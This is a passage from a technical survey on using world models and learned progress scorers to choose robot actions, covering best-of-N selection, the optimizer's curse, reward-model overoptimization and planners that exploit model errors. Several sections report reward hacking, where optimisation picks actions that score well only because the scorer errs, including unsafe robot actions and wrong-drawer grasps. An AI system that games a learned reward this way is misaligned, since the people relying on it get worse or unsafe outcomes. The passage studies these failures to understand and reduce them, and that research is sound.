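The predicted outcome can also influence an action while the policy is still generating it. *Progress-Guided Diffusion Policy for Vision-Language Robotic Manipulation* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, ProgressVLA. Its policy generates a *latent action*, a compact code for a whole chunk of actions, which a decoder turns into motor commands. The world model predicts the visual features that would follow from the latent action. A progress estimator then compares these features with the first image of the episode and the instruction, and outputs a progress score between 0 and 1.

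At each denoising step, the system pushes this code, $x$, towards higher predicted progress, as in the gradient steering described earlier. By the chain rule, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x\, g(F(s,x)) = \left(\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}\right)^{\top}\nabla g$$

The push therefore depends on how the world model's prediction *changes* with the action. A model can predict the usual outcome accurately and still be wrong about the effect of moving the fingers slightly higher.

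Yan and colleagues reduce the artefact problem by fine-tuning the progress estimator and the world model together. The estimator learns to give the right label to the world model's predicted features as well as to real ones. However, the label is elapsed time, so the estimator can fit it well without learning which of two actions from the same state is better.

The estimator's average error was 0.07 on CALVIN and 0.10 on real demonstrations, or seven and ten percentage points of progress. A real episode with guidance took about 53 chunks on average, so a typical chunk adds about two points, a fifth of the error on real demonstrations. The guidance might still point the right way, because an error that is the same for all nearby actions doesn't affect the gradient, but we can't tell from the average error alone whether it does.

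In simulation, guidance had a small effect. On CALVIN's chains of five instructions, it raised the average number of instructions completed in a row from 3.57 to 3.61 when the world model and progress estimator were trained only on CALVIN. The average rose to 3.68 when both were pretrained on a large collection of robot data. Pretraining the policy had raised the average more, from 3.24 to 3.57. Further training by reinforcement learning brought it to 3.73, although the share of fully completed chains fell from 56.4% to 52.0%. On LIBERO, guidance raised average success from 81.5% to 83.3%.

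On a real robot, success rose from 66% to 76% over 100 trials per method, a difference that could be due to chance. The number of chunks per episode fell by almost half, from 100.8 to 53.3. The hand's travel distance fell much less, from 0.96 to 0.81 metres, so the robot mainly moved farther with each chunk. Guidance from an elapsed-time estimator should have this effect, because the quickest way to raise the estimate is to make the scene resemble a later frame.

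ProgressVLA can also use its progress estimate to decide when to stop, which requires the estimate to be accurate at the end of the task. In a test with an added desk lamp, an estimator trained only on the target robot's data gave values above 0.9 near the end of 3.6% of successful demonstrations, compared with 80.8% for a pretrained estimator.

### Checking that the action fits its imagined future

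A world action model generates an action and a future together, but executing the action may not produce that future. Ahmed, Mostajabdaveh and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through the Illusion*, show a predicted video in which a banana stays beside the gripper. In the actual run, the robot pushes it away. Their method, WISE, therefore adds two checks to the progress score:

$$R = r_{exec} + r_{cons} + r_{task}$$

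Each part lies between 0 and 1. The first, $r_{exec}$, falls when the commands exceed the robot's limits or imply jerky motion. For $r_{cons}$, an *inverse dynamics model* estimates from the predicted images which commands would have produced the robot's motion, and WISE compares these with the proposed commands. This score is the average of two numbers. The first is $e^{-L}$, where $L$ is the average difference between the estimated and proposed commands, measured in standard deviations, so a difference of 0.5 gives 0.61. The second is the share of steps in which the estimated and proposed commands match on whether the gripper is open. Finally, $r_{task}$ is Robometer's progress estimate for the final predicted image.

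WISE doesn't train Robometer on predicted images, so an artefact in one can distort its score. The consistency check compares only the robot's motion, so a candidate still passes if the predicted arm closes exactly as commanded on a banana that would roll away in reality.

With four candidates per decision, WISE raised the success rate of Cosmos 3 Edge, a world action model, from 6% to 24% on RoboLab, a simulated benchmark. Robometer alone reached 20%, the consistency check alone 16% and the execution check alone 10%. Each figure comes from 50 episodes, so WISE succeeded in two more episodes than Robometer alone. On LIBERO, with 2,000 episodes per method, another world action model succeeded 75.1% of the time without selection, 77.4% with Robometer and 78.3% with WISE. Ahmed and colleagues put the difference between Robometer and WISE at about one standard error. Selecting by predicted progress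 therefore accounts for most of the measured gain, and the tests don't establish that the two checks add to it.

### Simulating only when the sampled action looks doubtful

If most of a policy's actions are good enough, simulating every decision wastes time. Zhou, Chen and colleagues, in *τ0-WM*, use a cheaper check first:

1. The policy samples four chunks.
2. The system adds noise to each chunk and measures how well the policy's own denoising direction would restore it.
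3. If the best chunk passes a threshold, the robot executes it without any simulation.
4. Otherwise, a world model predicts a video and a progress curve for all four chunks.
5. The system gives the video with the highest predicted progress back to the policy, which generates a new chunk to bring about that future.

Because of the last step, the robot executes a new chunk instead of one of the four original ones. The new chunk may be better, but the system doesn't simulate it before the robot moves.

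The denoising check measures how typical a chunk is of the policy, so if the policy consistently grasps the cup in the wrong place, the bad grasp passes and the simulator never runs. When the simulator does run, each chunk is scored by the highest point on its predicted progress curve, so a chunk that lifts the cup and then drops it could still score highly for the lift. Training partly counters this by giving negative labels to an entire failed stage and by including many failures and recoveries in the simulator's data.

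Zhou and colleagues tested the method on two real tasks, placing a tissue and a pen in a box, with 20 single attempts at each. The policy alone succeeded in 17 of the 40 attempts, adding the denoising check raised this to 20, and adding simulation raised it to 24. The gain was larger on the pen task, where successes rose from six to ten. Successes increased with each addition, as the design would predict, but with 40 attempts per method the differences could be chance.

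### Choosing between continuing, looking again and replanning

*ForkCast* chooses between continuing with the policy's action chunk, looking again and replanning. Its world model predicts visual features 64 steps ahead for each option, and a small network turns them into a progress score. Because continuing is one of the options, comparing the scores determines both whether to intervene and how, so the system needs no separate failure detector.

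The researchers collected training data by same-state branching, trying different responses from the same state and recording how far each left the object from its goal. The scorer therefore learned from actual differences in outcome between those responses, which ordinary demonstrations don't contain. They tested the scorer on five tasks with π0.5 as the policy. In some episodes the target object slipped by 4 cm, and in others a pillar hid it from the camera. Each figure comes from 30 episodes.

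| Method | No disturbance | Slip | Hidden object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 53.3% | 10.0% | 16.7% |
| Fixed schedule of new camera views | 36.7% | 10.0% | 23.3% |
| Fixed schedule of replanning | 70.0% | 33.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct progress scorer | 56.7% | 23.3% | 16.7% |
| ForkCast | 76.7% | 33.3% | 26.7% |
| Choice by real progress | 83.3% | 36.7% | 26.7% |

Each fixed repair helped with one disturbance and either didn't help or did harm with the other, so choosing between them was useful. The direct scorer learned from the same branches but didn't predict the future state. In 16 recorded decisions where the responses led to different amounts of progress, ForkCast picked the best response 12 times, random choice six times and the direct scorer four times. This favours simulation, but ForkCast's world model started from a large pretrained one, while the direct scorer was a small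 network added to a frozen image encoder, so the benefit may come partly from the world model's pretraining.

The bottom row shows the results of always choosing the response that actually made the most progress over the 64 steps. This succeeded in only one more of the 60 disturbed episodes than ForkCast did, so better predictions would have added little. More than two thirds of these episodes failed even with perfect information about short-term progress. Further improvement would need better responses to choose from or a progress measure that accounts for later steps.

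DreamSteer also adds predefined movements to the action chunks sampled from the policy. A latent world model predicts the outcome of each candidate, and a value model ranks the predicted outcomes. On four real-robot benchmarks with unfamiliar objects, this raised the success rate from 23.75% to 66.25%. The predefined movements may explain much of the gain, because they give the robot options the policy might never sample.

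### Predicting a web page before clicking

Web agents can use the same method with text instead of images. WebDreamer, an early example, prompts a language model to describe what would happen after each candidate click or text entry. The model then rates how far the described result would advance the user's request, and the agent performs the highest-rated candidate. Simulation is useful because an agent can't undo some actions, such as placing an order.

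A written prediction is compact, but it can leave out the detail that matters. For example, if a button marked "Continue" submits an order immediately, the language model may still predict an order review page, since many shops have one. That description contains no visible artefact that would lead a scorer reading only the text to lower its score.

### What simulation costs

Predicting images takes far longer than scoring a chunk directly. SITCOM took 35 seconds to plan with five candidates and 160 seconds with 25. On RoboLab, WISE increased the average time per episode from about 15 minutes to 51. GPC took about three seconds per decision on a real robot, and the world model accounted for at least 90% of the running time.

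Predicting features instead of images can be faster. ForkCast takes 1.44 seconds to compare three responses. That excludes generating the responses and moving the camera, which the robot must do before every comparison, even if it then continues as planned. On the real robot, raising the camera takes about five seconds.

More hardware can shorten planning time. *Cosmos Policy* uses one GPU per candidate, but it still executes each chunk in full to avoid planning more often. On its real two-armed robot, a chunk lasts two seconds, and the system doesn't replan during that time even if an object slips.

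Collecting the additional data can also take a lot of work. To adapt ForkCast to a real robot, the researchers recorded 360 branches. Before each one, someone put the objects back by hand, and the robot replayed its earlier actions to return the arm to the same position.

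## Why the top-scoring action is overrated, above all when it is unfamiliar

A scorer that is right on average still overrates the actions it selects. Each score combines an action's true value with the scorer's error, so an action can score highest because it is good or because the scorer overestimated it. This happens whether the scorer rates actions directly or by their simulated outcomes. The overrating is worst for unfamiliar actions, those rare or absent in the training data for states like the current one, because the scorer's errors on them are usually larger.

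### Selection when all errors are equally large

Suppose that the true progress $t_i$ of each candidate varies around a mean $\mu$ with standard deviation $\sigma_t$, and that the scorer adds an error $e_i$ with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_e$:

$$s_i = t_i + e_i$$

Suppose also that both are normally distributed and independent of each other and across candidates. The scores then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2}$. Let $m_N$ be the expected maximum of $N$ draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100. The top score averages $m_N\sqrt{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2}$ above the mean.

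Only part of this lead is real. For normal variables, the expected true progress of a candidate with score $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[t \mid s] = \mu + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2}\,(s-\mu)$$

Putting the winner's average score into this formula splits its lead in two:

$$\text{true gain} = \frac{m_N\,\sigma_t^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2}}, \qquad \text{overestimation} = \frac{m_N\,\sigma_e^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_t^2+\sigma_e^2}}$$

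For example, suppose the true progress of 16 candidates has a standard deviation of $\sigma_t = 0.02$ and the scorer's errors have a standard deviation of $\sigma_e = 0.06$. The scores then have a standard deviation of 0.063, so the winner's predicted lead over an average candidate is 1.77 × 0.063, or about 11 percentage points of task progress. Its true lead is a tenth of that, about one point. Choosing with a perfect scorer would have gained 3.5 points.

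Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper on decision analysis, where people rank projects by estimated value and are then disappointed by the one they pick. In their example, three alternatives have equal true values and the estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The alternative with the highest estimate falls short of that estimate by 0.85 on average. The average shortfall drops to 0.54 when the true values are one unit apart and to 0.07 when they are three units apart, according to figures Smith and Winkler corrected in 2007. The curse is strongest when the alternatives are nearly equal, as a policy's samples often are.

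The effect doesn't depend on the errors being normally distributed. If each score is right on average for its own candidate, the expected highest score is at least as high as the best true value, which no choice can exceed. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) uses Jensen's inequality to derive the same optimistic bias for what it calls empirical optimization, where someone picks whatever did best on a sample of data.

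Other error distributions can make the overestimation larger, though. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, prove a bound that holds for any errors. If $\sigma_e$ is the spread of the errors across the N candidates at hand, the winner's error can exceed the average error by at most

$$\sigma_e\sqrt{N-1}$$

For 16 candidates, the bound is 3.9 standard deviations, compared with an average of at most 1.8 under the normal model. The extreme case occurs when the scorer badly overrates one candidate and makes the same error on all the others. The invented cup example comes close. The scorer overrated the rim pinch by 20 points, which is 15.8 more than its average error on the four grasps and just under the bound of 16.1.

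Anyone who knows $\sigma_t$ and $\sigma_e$ can correct the winner's score by shrinking its lead. In the example, dividing every candidate's lead by ten leaves their order unchanged, so the robot still executes the same action. *Valuing Winners* (2026) likewise treats estimating a selected option's value and choosing the best option as separate aims. The correction matters when a rule uses the size of the score, such as a threshold for stopping, or when developers want to know how much selection helped. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that a decision rule can appear to have large benefits that don't exist when it is evaluated with the model that produced it. They found this practice in 53 of the 55 papers they sampled from a leading management journal. A robot developer would be doing the same by presenting the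 high average score of the executed actions as evidence that the scorer works.

### Untried actions win by having larger errors

So far, choosing the top-scoring action has produced a real gain, though a smaller one than predicted. It can do harm when the scorer's errors are much larger on some candidates than on others. Suppose 14 of the 16 candidates are familiar. Each would make true progress of 0.05, and the scorer's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.01. The other two are untried. Each would set the task back by 0.05, and the scorer's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.15. All errors are still independent and normally distributed with a mean of zero.

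The best-scoring familiar candidate gets about 0.067. An untried action beats it only if its score is overestimated by at least 0.117, or 0.78 standard deviations, which happens 22% of the time. With two untried actions, the chance that at least one beats it is $1 - (1 - 0.22)^2$, or 39%.

With ten times as many familiar and untried actions, the best familiar score rises only to 0.076. Each of the 20 untried actions still has a 20% chance of beating that score, so the chance that at least one does is $1 - 0.8^{20}$, or about 99%.

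| | 16 candidates | 160 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an untried action wins | 39% | 99% |
| Average predicted progress of the winner | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| Average true progress of the winner | 0.01 | −0.05 |
| Average true progress of a random choice | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Comparing more candidates raises the chosen action's predicted progress but lowers its true progress. With 16 candidates, the robot already does worse than picking at random.

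The result depends on three assumptions. First, the scorer's errors are independent. If it made one shared error on all the untried actions, one of them would win only about a fifth of the time, however many there were. Real scorers probably fall in between, because similar actions tend to get similar errors. Second, the scorer is as likely to underrate an untried action as to overrate it. If it consistently underrated them, they would rarely win. Third, the untried actions are worse. In the earlier branching experiments, most displaced chunks did worse than the policy's own, but some rescued a failing robot, so always rejecting unfamiliar actions would prevent some recoveries.

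Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustment, which shrinks each estimate according to its uncertainty. When some estimates are more uncertain than others, this changes the ranking of the actions, because untried actions lose most of their advantage. The system would need to know how uncertain each score is, and uncertainty penalties are an attempt to estimate this.

### When more candidates make the result worse

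The effect of sampling more candidates has been studied most closely in language models, where best-of-N selects one of N sampled answers. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced human judges with a large reward model so that they could grade as many answers as they needed. This model labelled pairs of answers, and smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters learned from the labels. The researchers then selected answers with a small model and graded them with the large one. As the number of samples *n* grew, the grade first rose and then fell, roughly following

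$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}}$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far selection shifts the distribution of answers from the language model's own. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small reward model, and the grade peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. The researchers chose this formula using data up to *n* = 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000. The distance grows slowly, from 1.35 at *n* = 16 to 2.43 at *n* = 1,000, so choosing among 16 samples shifts the distribution more than half as far as choosing among 1,000.

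Equal, independent normal errors can't produce such a peak. With such errors, a higher score always means higher expected quality, so the true gain keeps growing with *n*, however slowly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton attribute the decline mainly to answers outside the small model's training distribution. For example, longer answers may be better within the training data, but the model may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

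Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe the effect of sampling through the ranks of the scores. Let $r(u)$ be the average true quality of answers at percentile $u$ of the scores, with $u$ between 0 and 1. The expected quality of the best of *n* is

$$f(n) = \int_0^1 r(u)\, n u^{n-1}\, du$$

As *n* grows, the factor $n u^{n-1}$ puts nearly all the weight on the highest percentiles, so the result depends on whether the very highest scores are trustworthy. Khalaf and colleagues list four possible patterns: quality can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. They call the rise and fall inevitable for a broad class of methods, but their theorem also allows the other three. In the same theorem, they claim that $f$ changes direction at most once for any bounded true quality. This is too general,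 because $f$ can change direction twice if quality is high at middling scores, low above them and high again at the very top. For best-of-N, the claim holds if $r(u)$ changes direction at most once.

The robot example can follow the rise-and-fall pattern, for instance when each sampled candidate has a one-in-eight chance of being untried. The chosen action's average true progress is then 0.038 with one candidate, rises to 0.043 with two, and falls to 0.030 with eight. Comparing two helps because an untried action usually scores lower than a familiar one. But 95% of candidates that score above 0.08 are untried, and a large sample usually contains one of these.

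A bound by Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, separates the benefit of sampling from its cost. For true rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the answer selected by best-of-N falls short of a good comparison policy by at most

$$\frac{C}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

$C$ measures coverage and is large if the language model rarely produces answers like those of the comparison policy. $\varepsilon^2$ is the reward model's mean squared error on the language model's answers to the same prompt. The first term shrinks as N grows because the sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows because rare answers can have large errors. An answer with a probability of 1/N can have an error as large as $\varepsilon\sqrt{N}$ while adding no more than $\varepsilon^2$ to the mean squared error. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and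 N = 16, that error can be 0.2, and the answer has a 64% chance of appearing in the sample.

The bound holds only if $N$ is large enough relative to $C$. Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the loss grows with $\sqrt{N}$, but these are worst cases, and a reward model whose errors are spread evenly can do much better. In robotics, $\varepsilon$ has to be measured on the candidates the system actually compares, because a scorer's error on ordinary policy samples is weak evidence of its error on chunks displaced by 10 cm.

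More training data raises the number of samples that can be useful. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, show that in their model the true gain can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of true quality, $K$ is the allowed KL divergence, $M$ is the number of training comparisons and $p$ is the probability that a given answer is relevant to the prompt. For best-of-N, $K$ is about $\log N - 1$ when N is large. Once N far exceeds the number of relevant comparisons, further sampling can't raise this limit. Their model treats the quality of every answer as independent, so comparing two answers reveals nothing about similar ones. A network that generalises well could therefore exceed the limit. In their experiments with language models, however, the predicted dependence on $M$ fitted closely.

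### Confident scores without data, and tests that miss them

Training fits a network's outputs to recorded actions but doesn't determine its outputs for other actions. Suppose the recorded grasps are all between 6 and 10 cm above the table, and lower grasps succeed more often. A simple classifier might learn that a grasp at height $h$ centimetres succeeds with probability $\sigma(8-h)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a probability. This gives 12% at 10 cm and 88% at 6 cm. At 3 cm it gives 99%, although no robot in the data went that low and the fingers might hit the table. The classifier is most confident where it has no data, because its output depends on the grasp's distance from the boundary between success and failure, not its distance from the recorded grasps. A larger network can learn more complicated functions, but its outputs away from the data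 are just as unconstrained. If a progress predictor outputs only one number, that number doesn't show whether the action is unlike the recorded ones.

Training several scorers and comparing their outputs can reveal some of these errors. However, Bakshi and Bose found that disagreement among five scorers understated the true spread of errors by a factor of up to 2.8, because scorers trained on the same labels share mistakes.

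A scorer can have a low average test error and still make large errors on untried actions, because the test set contains few of them. In the example with 14 familiar and two untried candidates, suppose untried actions make up 1% of the test set. The scorer's root-mean-square error on that set is only 0.018, yet the robot would choose an untried action in 39% of its decisions.

Bakshi and Bose measured the same discrepancy on simulated robots. Their scorers learned from comparisons between pairs of short recordings. The planner started from the plan of a policy trained by imitation, generated 256 noisy versions and executed an average weighted by their scores, so it altered the candidates as well as ranking them. It predicted outcomes with the exact simulator, so its predictions added no errors. On a drawer-opening task, a scorer trained on 500 synthetic comparisons ordered 88% of held-out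 pairs correctly, but its scores for the planner's proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with the truth. The reverse happened with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, where the correlation was 0.08 on the labelled data and 0.66 on the proposals.

Accurate human labels didn't prevent the problem. Bakshi and Bose labelled pairs of drawer recordings themselves, and on the pairs where they had a preference, they agreed with the true order 97.6% of the time. The scorer trained on 300 of these pairs had the highest held-out accuracy, 97%. But when the planner strongly favoured the top-scoring plans, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs, while the policy without the planner opened it in all ten. Further tests pointed to the 55 pairs labelled as ties. When the true order replaced the labels on all 300 pairs, the robot opened the drawer in six of ten runs. The planner has to choose between similar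 plans, and the ties gave the scorer no information about which of two similar recordings was better.

Bakshi and Bose also tested plain best-of-N, which picks the highest-scoring of N noisy copies of the policy's action. On the drawer task, with a scorer trained on 500 comparisons, picking the highest-scoring of 16 copies gave an average true return of 530, compared with 755 for a single noisy copy. With 2,000 comparisons, best-of-N beat the single copy at every N. On a window-opening task, the weighted-average planner improved results even with the smallest set of labels, so a learned scorer doesn't always fail in this way.

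The overrated actions can also look entirely normal. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, used Robometer's scores to train a policy to open the middle one of several drawers. Before training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of simulated episodes and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. Robometer separated successes from failures well, with an AUROC of 0.850. This figure is a weighted average of two comparisons:

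$$A = \lambda\,A_{\text{wrong drawer}} + (1-\lambda)\,A_{\text{other failures}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of failures that opened the wrong drawer, here 17%. Robometer separated successes from other failures with an AUROC above 0.9, but from wrong-drawer episodes with only 0.539, barely better than chance. The many easy failures hid the weakness.

Training with Robometer raised successes by 10.2 points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. Training on the simulator's completion signal raised successes by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6. On a real robot, the policies trained with Robometer opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials, compared with 8.3% for the initial policy.

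Luo and colleagues explain this with a formula for how an optimised policy reweights an episode $\tau$ of the initial policy $\pi_0$:

$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Early in training, an outcome becomes more common if its average score $r$ is above the average for all episodes. Wrong-drawer episodes averaged 0.61 and successes 0.64, against an overall average of 0.32, so both became more common. Luo and colleagues tested training, not the selection of single actions, but sampling candidates with probabilities that rise exponentially with their scores weights them in the same way. If most candidates miss every handle, a chunk that opens the wrong drawer can be chosen because it looks like progress.

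### Choosing among up to 75 actions with a faulty simulator

In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how a larger N affects robot actions when the scorer is wrong. They used 60 cases (20 instructions at three levels of difficulty) from LIBERO-Safety, a simulated benchmark in which a robot has to complete tasks without touching obstacles or human hands, or grasping objects in forbidden ways. The policy, π0.5, sampled N = 1, 5, 10, 30, 50 or 75 action chunks per decision, and the researchers ran every condition ten times per case.

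The scorer simulates five steps of each chunk and averages a score for safety with a score for progress:

$$\hat{R}_i = 0.5\,\hat{S}_i + 0.5\,\hat{T}_i$$

The researchers gave this simulation one of three faults: noise with a standard deviation of 10 cm in each coordinate of the predicted object positions, a simulated arm that responded too weakly to commands, or one that responded too strongly. The robot always acted in the correct simulator, so the faults affected only its choices. The researchers then scored the executed actions again without the fault to measure how good they really were.

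| Scoring | Safe completion | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None (one sample) | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Exact simulator, 75 samples | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Noisy positions, 75 samples | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Arm responds too weakly, 75 samples | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm responds too strongly, 75 samples | 47.8% | 9.5% |

Over all 60 cases, scoring with all three faults still helped slightly, giving 47.0% safe completion and 9.1% violations. It achieved about half of the exact simulator's gain in safe completion but only a fifth of its reduction in violations. If we treat the episodes as independent, the 3.2-point rise in safe completion is about 1.4 standard errors, so it could be due to chance.

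The average hides cases in which a larger N did serious harm. Khattar and colleagues chose the following examples after seeing the results:

| Task and fault | Samples | Safe completion | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human safety, level 2, arm too strong | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% |
| Obstacle avoidance, level 0, arm too strong | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% | 4% → 16% |
| Handing over a soda can, noisy positions | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% |
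| Placing a banana, arm too weak | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% |

The first two rows come from 50 episodes per setting and the last two from ten. With 18 runs per case instead of ten, the human-safety result persisted, with safe completion falling from 77% to 64%, but the obstacle result weakened. In both groups, the predicted score also fell between 30 and 75 samples, so they don't fit the usual pattern in which the score rises while the outcome gets worse. That pattern does appear in obstacle avoidance with noisy positions, where, between 30 and 75 samples, the predicted score of the selected actions rose from 0.182 to 0.202, their true score fell slightly from 0.0229 to 0.0217, and safe completions fell from 16 to 10 out of 50.

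An unsafe action can score highest because the scorer predicts the violation but gives the action enough credit for progress to outweigh it, or because the scorer misses the violation. Khattar and colleagues isolated missed violations in 40 of the cases by considering only candidates predicted to be safe. With noisy positions, the number of decisions in which the selected action was unsafe rose from 95 with five candidates to 161 with 75. Part of this rise may come from 268 decisions that the five-candidate count excludes because none of the five was predicted to be safe. In separate episodes with the other two faults, the number of missed unsafe actions rose from 17 to 50 when the arm was too weak and from 16 to 42 when it was too strong. A filter that relies on the same faulty predictions can't remove any of these actions.

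The researchers tried two remedies with 75 samples. One, *soft selection*, draws a candidate at random, as V-GPS does, with probabilities proportional to $e^{\beta \hat{R}_i/\sigma_c}$, where $\sigma_c$ is the typical spread of the scores and a larger $\beta$ favours high scores more strongly. If the scores had equal, independent normal errors, the top-scoring candidate would still be the best choice on average, so soft selection could only lower the expected result. But it can help if the highest scores are less reliable than those just below them.

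With the arm too weak, $\beta = 16$ raised safe completion from 48.7% to 53.0% and lowered violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. With the arm too strong, $\beta = 8$ raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2% and lowered violations from 9.5% to 7.2%. With noisy positions, the best settings gained only one or two percentage points. These settings were the best of several tried on the same cases, which biases the results upward. The safe completion rates of 53.0% and 52.2% are higher than the 49.8% from always taking the top-scoring action in the exact simulator. This may be chance, or five simulated steps may be too few to identify the best action even without a fault.

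*Reweighting* replaces the equal weights for safety and progress with weights that would have selected better actions in saved decisions. With the arm too strong, it raised safe completions in the human-safety group from 34 to 43 out of 50, compared with soft selection using the original weights. Across the 57 cases that the researchers hadn't used to fit the weights for this fault, safe completion rose only from 52.3% to 53.9%. With the arm too weak, reweighting lowered safe completion from 54.2% to 48.8% and raised violations from 3.2% to 5.1%. With noisy positions, the fitted safety weight was zero, so the selection ignored predicted violations. Safe completion rose by 2.2 points on the cases used for fitting, and violations rose from 8.5% to 9.2%.

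## How search exploits the errors of a world model

Like gradient steering, a planner that keeps changing actions to improve their predicted outcomes can start from sound grasps and end at one that the policy never proposed and whose outcome the model overestimates. This is called *model exploitation*, where the system selects actions because the model wrongly predicts that they will do well.

### What pushes a plan towards an error

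The planners in this section mostly minimise a cost instead of maximising progress. The cost is usually the distance between the predicted final state and a goal, which the user specifies with an image. A world model that overestimates a plan therefore gives it too low a cost. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, write the predicted cost of a plan $a$ as its true cost minus the overestimation $\epsilon$:

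$$C_{\text{pred}}(a) = C_{\text{true}}(a) - \epsilon(a)$$

Gradient search moves the plan in the direction that lowers the predicted cost fastest, which is

$$-\nabla C_{\text{pred}}(a) = -\nabla C_{\text{true}}(a) + \nabla \epsilon(a)$$

The first term on the right lowers the true cost. The second raises the overestimation, which also lowers the predicted cost but doesn't bring the robot closer to the goal. While the plan is poor, many changes improve it, and the first term tends to be larger. Near the truly best plan, the first term shrinks towards zero, and the second accounts for most of the remaining change to the plan. The search stops where the two terms cancel, so that a small further change would add as much true cost as overestimation. That point is the truly best plan only if the overestimation is flat there.

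Even a small prediction error can mislead gradient search if its slope is steep. Suppose the true cost rises by 0.2 for every metre that the gripper ends up to the right, and the world model's error is $\epsilon(a) = 0.01\sin(100a)$, with $a$ in metres. The predicted cost is never wrong by more than 0.01, so it correctly ranks any two positions more than 10 cm apart. But the slope of the error reaches 1, five times the true slope, so gradient search gets stuck in a local minimum of the predicted cost a few centimetres from where it started. A model can therefore be useless for improving a plan by small steps even if it is good at comparing plans that are far apart.

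### Early accounts

In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent entirely inside a learned simulation of a game in which monsters throw fireballs. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to about 2,100. In early runs, the agent found ways of moving that kept the simulated monsters from shooting or made fireballs vanish as they formed, neither of which works in the real game.

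The world model samples each next state from a probability distribution, and a temperature setting controls how random the samples are. At a temperature of 0.1, the trained agent survived for 2,086 steps in the simulation but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than an agent acting at random (210). At 1.15, it survived for 918 steps in the simulation and 1,092 in the real game. More varied predictions make it harder for the agent to rely on a specific error in the model. Too much randomness also hurt performance, and the real score fell to 753 at 1.30. Training a policy inside the simulation is different from planning each action, but both search for behaviour that the model predicts will turn out well.

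*Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders* (Boney, Di Palo and colleagues, 2019) describes planning as an adversarial attack by the agent on its own model. In one test, the task was to raise production in a simulated chemical reactor with three valves from 100 to 130 kmol per hour. The researchers trained a network on data from a conventional controller, then optimised the valve settings by gradient search. The resulting plan changed the valves abruptly, and its outcome was far from the prediction, with the pressure above its limit of 300 kPa.

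Boney and colleagues also compared gradient search with CEM on Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot. Gradient search failed completely, while CEM reached an average return of 10,955. With a penalty for unfamiliar trajectories, gradient search reached 12,796 and CEM 12,967. The penalty clearly helped gradient search, but CEM's improvement is smaller than the spread of about 3,000 in its results. On Cartpole, where the only control pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole, neither planner exploited the model's errors. They concluded that the problem is worst when there are many controls, and that it is more likely to occur with a more efficient optimiser.

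### Why CEM seemed safe

Later researchers also treated CEM as the safer planner. *Reconstruction or Semantics?* (2026) gives CEM's robustness to compounding errors as one reason for using it, and describes gradient planners as sensitive to inaccuracies in the model. *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning* (2026) reports that CEM often has a higher success rate than gradient search but takes roughly ten times as long to plan.

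Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, subtracted the predicted distance to the goal from the distance they measured in the simulator after executing the plan. On 50 problems from PointMaze, a navigation task, this gap grew as gradient search continued, but was practically zero with CEM.

One reason to expect this is that CEM draws many samples. If the predicted cost has a narrow false dip, few samples fall into it, so it barely affects the refitted distribution. Gradient search follows the slope into the dip, however narrow it is. A remedy that worked for Agrawal and colleagues fits this explanation. They fine-tuned the world model on recorded data, slightly altered to increase its prediction error, which made the predicted cost vary more smoothly with the actions. Gradient search then rose from 76% to 92% success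 on PushT, a simulated block-pushing task, matching CEM. On Wall, where an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms, it rose from 80% to 96%, compared with 82% for CEM. Retraining on the planner's own trajectories did not help on either task.

A gradient-based planner can also avoid steep false slopes by changing how it uses gradients. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* describes one that outperforms both CEM and ordinary gradient search on long tasks.

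Sampling protects CEM only against narrow errors. If a model is wrong in the same direction over a wide range of actions, many samples can score well because of the error, and each round of refitting moves the distribution further towards it.

### A longer search can lose a good plan

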